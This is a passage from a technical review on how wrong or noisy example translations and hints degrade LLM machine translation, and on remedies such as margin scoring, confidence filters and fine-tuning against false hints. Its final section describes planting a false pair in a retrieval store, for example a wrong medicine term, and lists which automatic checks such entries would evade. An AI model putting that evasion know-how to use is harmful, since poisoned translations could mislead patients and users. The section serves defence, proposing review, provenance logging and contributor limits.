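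Noise on the target side did much more harm than noise on the source side, the same asymmetry that most studies of prompts found. Word-by-word German did the most harm, more than word-by-word Hausa. After training on it, the model translated literally in other directions too. It rendered *Das finde ich ehrlich gesagt sehr ärgerlich* as "The find I honestly said very annoying", while the model trained on clean pairs wrote "I find that really annoying."

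Zhu, Chen and colleagues suggest that the model knew too little Hausa to notice and imitate the flaws, so it learned from the Hausa pairs only that it should translate, while the German pairs also taught it to translate word by word. The comparison is uneven because the 11 directions included translation into and out of German but none with Hausa, so it could not detect damage to Hausa translations. Results from two languages are also weak evidence for a general rule about familiarity.

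This is compatible with the results on idioms, although models there adopted false hints more often in languages they knew less well. To pick up a habit such as literal translation, a model has to recognise what the flawed sentences have in common, which takes some knowledge of the language. It can copy a false meaning without that knowledge, and the less it knows, the less able it is to resist the error.

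Correct examples in the wrong languages also had different effects in fine-tuning and in prompts. When Llama 2 7B was fine-tuned only on Chinese-to-English pairs, its COMET score for translation into English from each language tested was at least 98.6% of its score after fine-tuning on all ten directions. In a prompt, examples in the wrong languages made translations much worse. The table gives COMET scores for German-to-English translation.

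| Examples in the prompt | One example | Three examples |
|---|---|---|
| German to English | 73.5 | 75.0 |
| German to French | 66.4 | 64.6 |
| Chinese to English | 56.7 | 54.8 |
| English to German | 56.0 | 44.4 |

The score with Chinese examples conflicts with Chitale and colleagues' finding that a wrong source language made only a marginal difference on average. The two studies used different languages and test sentences, and it is unclear which difference explains the conflict. In the study with the Chinese examples, the model learned the general task of translating into English from a thousand training pairs, but with one to three examples in the prompt it apparently followed more of their details, including the wrong language.

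## Choosing, checking and training against wrong examples

A model that never used its examples could not follow a wrong one. It would also meet the definition of robustness that Sun and colleagues use, under which fidelity should not fall when the supplied context is wrong. A more useful definition makes two demands: the model should keep the gain from good examples and limit the loss from bad ones. With $N$ for the score without examples, $G$ for the score with good ones and $W$ for the score with wrong ones, these are

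$$\text{gain} = G - N, \qquad \text{loss} = N - W$$

Most remedies shrink both, so each has to be judged by how much gain it gives up for the loss it avoids.

### Scoring pairs before they reach the prompt

Because retrieval programs usually compare only source sides, a false translation of a very similar sentence can come out on top.

Zhu, Cui and Xiong (2024) choose examples for translation prompts with a margin score for whole sentences and a separate check on words. Margin scores correct a weakness of plain similarity. A neural model can turn each sentence into a list of numbers, and the cosine of two such lists measures how close the sentences are in meaning. But a short, common sentence such as "Thank you very much" lies close to a great many others, so a high cosine means little for it. A margin score divides the cosine by the similarity that is normal for the two sentences. The form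 in wide use for finding translation pairs on the web is

$$\text{margin}(x, y) = \frac{\cos(x, y)}{\frac{1}{2k}\left(\sum_{z \in N_k(x)} \cos(x, z) + \sum_{z \in N_k(y)} \cos(y, z)\right)}$$

Here $N_k(x)$ is the set of the $k$ sentences in the other language closest to $x$, and $N_k(y)$ is the same for $y$. Suppose one pair has a cosine of 0.80 and its neighbours average 0.78, while another has a cosine of 0.70 and its neighbours average 0.45. The margin is 1.03 for the first pair and 1.56 for the second, so ranking by margin reverses the order given by cosine.

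A German sentence about a pharmacy paired with an English one about tablets would score badly on either measure. A translation that gives the closing time as seven instead of six would probably pass both, because the rest of the sentence matches. The camera descriptions that Fernando and colleagues found near the top of an automatic ranking have a similar error, since they give two different resolutions. A word-by-word check helps only if it can tell similar words apart. "Six" and "seven" occur in much the same sentences, so a program that compares words by their typical surroundings may accept one for the other. Comparing the numbers directly would catch the error.

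The errors that pass a check are harmful ones, since near misses generally did more damage than plainly irrelevant material in Tang and colleagues' work on program translation.

### Damaged sources that are worth keeping

A filter can also reject too many examples. In *Can Large Language Models Learn Translation Robustness from Noisy-Source In-context Demonstrations?*, Pan, Leng and Xiong (2024) tested whether damaged examples help a model translate damaged sentences. They changed characters or words in the examples' source sentences, affecting about 30% of the words, and left the translations clean. For each test sentence, they retrieved the most similar examples from a clean pool, a pool that mixed clean and damaged sources, or a pool with the same kind of damage as the test sentence.

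The table gives BLEU scores for Baichuan2-13B-Chat, a Chinese model of 2023, translating from Chinese into English.

| Five examples from | Clean test sentences | Damaged characters | Damaged words | Both kinds of damage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No examples | 14.77 | 11.97 | 9.53 | 10.64 |
| Clean pool | 25.86 | 20.64 | 18.10 | 19.39 |
| Mixed pool | 26.45 | 21.98 | 18.57 | 20.44 |
| Pool with the same damage | 25.86 | 22.35 | 17.59 | 21.20 |

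For clean test sentences, the pool with the same damage is the clean pool, so those two scores match. The mixed pool did slightly better than the clean one in every column. Unlike a clean example, one with a misspelt source and a correct translation shows the model how to translate misspelt text correctly.

The benefit was usually a point or two, though the smaller Baichuan2 model gained more than three points when translating sentences with damaged characters from English into Chinese. Pan and colleagues' tables contain exceptions to the advantage, which they describe as consistent. For instance, the mixed pool lowered the smaller model's score for translating clean sentences from Indonesian into Chinese from 19.56 to 19.05.

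The effect is less clear on real social-media text. Without examples, the smaller Baichuan2 model averaged 15.40 BLEU over ten kinds of Chinese noise, compared with 16.61 with one noisy example and 14.08 with five. Pan and colleagues had no clean text of the same kind for comparison, so these scores can't show whether the noise in the examples helped or hurt.

These results fit the earlier finding that jumbling the source sides made almost no difference to GPT-3. A filter should therefore check the target side, and whether the two sides match, more strictly than the spelling of the source. Customer messages full of typing errors may make good examples if a competent translator translated them.

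### Filtering by confidence

Some remedies leave the prompt alone and change how the model uses it. Sun and colleagues tested one called CK-PLUG on their idiom hints, with Qwen2.5-7B as the translator. It requires no training. At each token, the method computes the model's predictions with the hint and without it, and compares their entropy $H$, which is low when the model is confident. In simplified form, with $c$ for the hint, the rule is

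$$p_t = \begin{cases} \tfrac{1}{2}\, p(\cdot \mid x, c) + \tfrac{1}{2}\, p(\cdot \mid x) & \text{if the hint lowers } H \\ p(\cdot \mid x) & \text{if the hint raises } H \end{cases}$$

A hint gets half the weight in choosing the next token when it makes the model more confident, and no weight when it makes the model less confident.

The rule works only if good hints raise the model's confidence and bad ones lower it, and neither is always true. Opposite hints had made this model more confident than it was with no hint, so the filter lets many false hints through. In Hindi, the model is often confident in a wrong reading of the idiom. A correct hint contradicts that reading and can raise the entropy, and the filter then removes the information the model lacked. With correct hints in Hindi, the filter lowered fidelity from 2.1 to 1.5.

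### Training on false hints

Sun and colleagues also fine-tuned the model to resist. In the added training examples the hint gave the opposite of the idiom's meaning while the target translation stayed correct, so the model could reduce its training error only by disregarding the hint. They had between 507 sentence pairs (Hindi) and 1,456 (Japanese), and built three training sets of equal size from each collection:

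- every sentence three times, with no hint
- every sentence once with no hint and twice with an opposite hint
- every sentence once with no hint, once with an opposite hint and once with a correct one

The set without hints serves as a control, because practice at translating idioms might help by itself. The table gives fidelity.

| Remedy | French, no hint | French, correct | French, opposite | Japanese, correct | Japanese, opposite | Hindi, correct | Hindi, opposite |
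|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.5 | 2.5 | 0.7 | 2.4 | 0.9 | 2.1 | 0.3 |
| Confidence filter | 1.5 | 2.4 | 1.3 | 2.1 | 1.3 | 1.5 | 0.6 |
| Training without hints | 1.9 | 2.4 | 1.1 | 2.4 | 0.9 | 2.2 | 0.4 |
| Training with opposite hints | 1.9 | 2.2 | 1.8 | 1.9 | 1.4 | 1.7 | 0.8 |
| Training with both kinds | 1.9 | 2.3 | 1.7 | 2.0 | 1.4 | 2.0 | 0.7 |

Training with opposite hints raised the fidelity score for French from 0.7 to 1.8 when the model was tested with opposite hints, but lowered it from 2.5 to 2.2 when the hints were correct. Part of the improvement came from practice alone, since the control, which trained without any hints, also raised the score under opposite hints to 1.1.

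Training on opposite hints cut the loss from a false hint in French from 0.8 to 0.1, but it also cut the gain from a correct one from 1.0 to 0.3. The model seems to have learned mostly to ignore hints, though the context adoption rates show that it also learned to distinguish correct hints from false ones to some extent. The control model adopted 44% of correct French hints and 49% of opposite ones, whereas the model trained on opposite hints adopted 30% and 11%.

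The training also made the model rely less on hints that were correct but badly written. When the hints had the right words in the wrong order, Hindi fidelity fell from 1.9 in the untuned model to 1.5 in the tuned one. Including correct hints in the training raised this score to 1.7 and kept nearly all of the benefit of correct hints in Hindi.

Sun and colleagues consider the confidence filter's benefit marginal and prefer training. In absolute terms the French figures support them, at 1.8 against 1.3 under opposite hints. But the fine-tuned models already translate better without hints. Relative to its own starting point, the filter in French kept a gain of 0.9 and cut the loss to 0.2, a better trade-off than either kind of training with false hints achieved. Nobody has tried the filter on a model trained this way.

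### How many wrong hints are too many

Whether to supply hints at all depends on how often they are wrong. Sun and colleagues do not calculate a limit, but their table contains the figures for one, and the calculation that follows is an addition to their work. Suppose a share $w$ of the hints is opposite in meaning and the rest are correct. Average fidelity with hints is then $(1-w)G + wW$, and hints stop paying when this falls to $N$:

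$$w^{*} = \frac{G - N}{G - W} = \frac{\text{gain}}{\text{gain} + \text{loss}}$$

For the untuned Qwen2.5-7B translating French into English, this is $(2.5 - 1.5)/(2.5 - 0.7)$, or about 56%. For Hindi it is $(2.1 - 0.8)/(2.1 - 0.3)$, or about 72%. The model would translate Hindi idioms better on average with hints than without, even if seven in ten hints gave the opposite meaning.

The model can tolerate more false hints in the language it knows less well, even though it adopts them more readily there. It knows fewer of that language's idioms, so a correct hint helps more and a false one does less harm. A high tolerance for false hints therefore reflects how poor the translations are without any hints.

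Training data size alone doesn't determine how the languages rank. Japanese, which has more data than Hindi, has the highest limit at 87%, because opposite hints lowered its score by only 0.2 points. A better model doesn't have higher limits either. The scores that Sun and colleagues report for Claude Sonnet 4 give limits of 56% for Hindi and only 20% for French, where the model could already translate most of the idioms correctly.

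The published scores are rounded to one decimal place, and rounding alone could put the limits anywhere from 50% to 61% for French and from 67% to 78% for Hindi. The assumption about the errors affects the limits more. Distorted hints lowered the untuned model's French score by only 0.1 points, which would put the limit at 91%, and caused no measurable loss in Hindi. But a user may mind a reversed meaning more than a clumsy literal translation. If each point lost to a false hint counts double, the limits drop to about 38% for French and 57% for Hindi.

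By the same calculation, training with opposite hints gives better average fidelity than the untuned model once more than about 21% of French hints or 44% of Hindi hints are wrong. For training with both kinds of hint, the thresholds are about 17% for French and 20% for Hindi. These figures are even rougher than the earlier ones because they rest on differences of a few tenths, but they suggest that when 90% of hints are correct, training the model against wrong ones would slightly lower average fidelity.

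### Contrast between training examples

Malu, Malu and colleagues (2026), in *Contrast Matters*, studied how fine-tuning affects a model's use of full examples, some of which may be irrelevant. They trained four open models with 1 to 8 billion parameters to translate from English into German, Hindi, Tamil and Lithuanian. They put up to five examples in each training prompt and varied only how they chose them.

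The models fine-tuned with randomly chosen examples learned to translate without relying on them. Their COMET scores hardly rose when the prompt contained a close match for the test sentence, and with a close match they did worse than models fine-tuned without examples. This qualifies the earlier finding by Alves and colleagues that training with random examples almost eliminated hallucinations. Part of that reduction may have come from the models relying less on the examples.

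When Malu and colleagues always chose the most similar examples, the models did use close matches, but they translated less well without one and were more likely to copy from the examples. Given the sentence "The list below contains adverse reactions seen in clinical trials" to translate into Lithuanian, a version of Qwen copied, word for word, an example's translation of a sentence about the lactose in each tablet. A small Llama model, given a sentence about the Iraq Study Group to translate into Tamil, copied the translation of one about a fire at a prison in Iraq. The examples in both prompts were random, and the two sentences about Iraq had little in common beyond the country's name.

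Their remedy is to train on a mix of prompts. Half have random examples, a quarter have only similar ones, and a quarter have one similar example among random ones. In a tenth of the all-random or all-similar prompts, a paraphrase of the test sentence with its correct translation replaces one example. Across 32 combinations of model, language and test set, models trained this way were among the best at every level of similarity. They also translated both of the sentences above instead of copying.

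It is less certain which parts of the recipe matter. When Malu and colleagues removed the paraphrases, scores fell where the prompt contained a very close match. The recipe without paraphrases did no better than a plain mixture of all-random and all-similar prompts, so the quarter of prompts with a single similar example added nothing measurable in that test.

To measure copying, they shuffled the translations so that none stood beside its own source. One source was a paraphrase of the test sentence, at position $i^{*}$. The score is the highest overlap between the output $\hat{y}$ and any translation except the one at that position:

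$$\text{copy score} = \mathbb{E}\left[\max_{i \neq i^{*}} \text{sim}(\hat{y}, y_i)\right]$$

Under this exception, the score does not penalize a model for blind copying if it finds the paraphrase and reproduces the false translation beside it, because the model has responded to relevance. Contrast in training therefore protects against copying from an irrelevant example, but it gives no practice in rejecting a relevant example whose translation is wrong. It may even make the model rely more on close matches. The obvious next experiment would be to add false translations to the close matches, as Sun and colleagues did with hints.

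### Fragments that a person can inspect

The fragment lists of Bouthors and colleagues protect in a different way, by showing some of what the model took from the examples before it wrote the translation. They improve quality only slightly. With three retrieved examples, listing fragments raised the average score over 16 combinations of subject and language from 46.3 to 46.7 BLEU and from 86.5 to 86.7 COMET. On texts from the GNOME desktop software, which were not in the training data, BLEU rose from 65.4 to 65.6.

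Listing fragments helped more when the retrieved examples covered few of the words in the reference translation. An almost identical example already leads to a good translation, but when an example is only loosely related, listing fragments helps the model find the useful phrase among the irrelevant text. This makes translation more robust to irrelevant examples, which are one kind of bad example. The experiments included no deliberately wrong pairs.

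The model's list of fragments could expose a wrong pair. If it contained the line *Tropfen* → "tablets", a reviewer or a program could compare that line with a glossary and trace it to the stored pair it came from. But the trace is often incomplete. When the source side of a fragment appeared word for word in an example, the model's translation matched the example's wording only about 35% of the time, compared with about 70% for the larger model that had produced the training data. In the other cases, the model wrote its own version. That might sometimes prevent an error from a bad pair, but the stored pairs may still have influenced a fragment that can't be traced to them. The model also doesn't have to use its fragments in the final translation.

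### Falling back on the answer without examples

Halawi and colleagues found that false labels come to dominate a model's predictions in its later layers. Wynn, Jazbec and colleagues (2026), in *Controlling the Risk of Corrupted Contexts for Language Models via Early-Exiting*, use this finding to guard against harmful contexts. Their method computes a provisional answer after each layer from the middle of the network onwards. The model outputs the first answer whose probability reaches a threshold $\lambda$ and stops there. If no layer reaches the threshold, the method discards the context and gives the answer the model would have produced without it.

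To choose the threshold, they measure how much worse the model does with context than without:

$$\ell_c(\lambda) = \ell(\text{answer with context}) - \ell(\text{answer without context})$$

Here $\ell$ is the error on one question, so $\ell_c$ is positive when the context did harm and negative when it helped. The method then uses a set of questions with known answers to find a threshold that keeps the average of $\ell_c$ below a chosen limit $\epsilon$.

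An earlier method set every negative value to zero, which threw away the evidence that some contexts help. Wynn and colleagues keep the negative values by rescaling them. On eight classification tasks with Llama models, with a limit of 0.05, this let the models stop earlier and use 53% fewer layers on average than with the earlier method. It also changes what the limit promises. If a share $w$ of the contexts is bad, with an average loss $L$, and the rest bring an average gain $g$, the method requires only that

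$$wL - (1 - w)g \leq \epsilon$$

When $\epsilon$ is zero, this is the break-even condition for the idiom hints. Large gains from good context can offset serious harm from bad context, and Wynn and colleagues report that some tasks require choosing between gaining from good context and avoiding harm from bad context.

They also tested the method on short-answer questions about a passage, where some passages contain only a plausible wrong answer. The model fell back on the answer it gives without the passage for 3.0% of the misleading passages and 0.9% of the helpful ones. When it did so for a misleading passage, that answer was better than the one from stopping early 71% of the time. The method fell back more often for misleading passages, as it should, but still relied on stopping early for 97% of them.

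Nobody has tried this on translation, and there are reasons to expect difficulty. Wynn and colleagues note that a threshold for each token suits short answers better than long outputs, where the harmful part may be one or two words that the model produces with confidence. "Tablets" in a sentence about drops is such a word. They also leave prompts that mix helpful and harmful material for later work, and translation prompts with several examples normally contain such a mix.

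A cruder fallback, which needs no access to the model's layers, is to have the model translate each sentence with and without examples and compare the results. A medicine, number or negation that appears only in the version with examples is worth checking. This takes twice as much computation, and it works only where the translation without examples is good enough to compare with, which rules out Efik or Ladin, where most of the differences would be improvements.

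### Planted examples

The calculations so far assume that errors fall more or less at random. But Wynn and colleagues list malice as well as user error among the causes of bad context, and someone who plants a wrong example can choose its subject, so the average error rate is a poor measure of the risk. In a store of 100,000 pairs, one false entry is 0.001% of the total, far below any break-even limit. But if that entry is about a particular medicine, retrieval by similarity may put it into the prompt whenever someone translates a sentence about that medicine.

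Security depends mainly on who can add to the store of examples. A translation memory that only staff translators can edit has few possible sources of error. A store filled from the web is open to anyone who can publish a page, and one that collects users' corrections is open to every user. Malu and colleagues recommend their training for stores that grow through user feedback, because the model can benefit from a new pair immediately, without retraining. For the same reason, a wrong pair can mislead the model before anyone has reviewed it.

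The usual checks differ in what they can catch. The table gives expectations based on how each one works, because the studies of these remedies did not test them against someone trying to evade them.

| Check | Should catch | Likely to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Similarity or margin score for each pair | Unrelated sentences | One wrong word in a sound translation |
| Language identification | A target side in the wrong language | Any error of meaning |
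| Comparison of numbers, names and glossary terms | Wrong doses, dates and known terms | Terms outside the glossary, and errors in the glossary |
| Comparison with a translation made without examples | Content that enters only with the example | Terms the model does not know |
| The model's confidence | Some hints that conflict with what the model knows | False hints that raise confidence |

Automatic scores are least reliable for fluent pairs that are correct except for one term, which is where a deliberate error would do most harm. Someone with access to the scoring program could also see which entries pass. Human review of every pair is too expensive for a large store, but an organisation can review only entries that concern doses, legal obligations or other terms where a mistake would be serious, and keep new entries of this kind out of prompts until someone has checked them.

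Agreement among examples is poor evidence that they are correct if they share an origin. Repeated false labels carried extra weight in Bodner's decision model, and repeated false terms may do the same in translation. Limiting the number of examples from any one contributor in a prompt would reduce that risk, as would counting copies of the same pair as one example.

Some errors will get through, so records matter as well. If the store keeps the author and date of each entry, and the system logs which entries went into each prompt, an administrator who finds one false pair can remove the others from the same source and identify the translations that need checking. However, deleting planted pairs from the store does not remove their influence from a model already fine-tuned on them, because that influence remains in the model's parameters.
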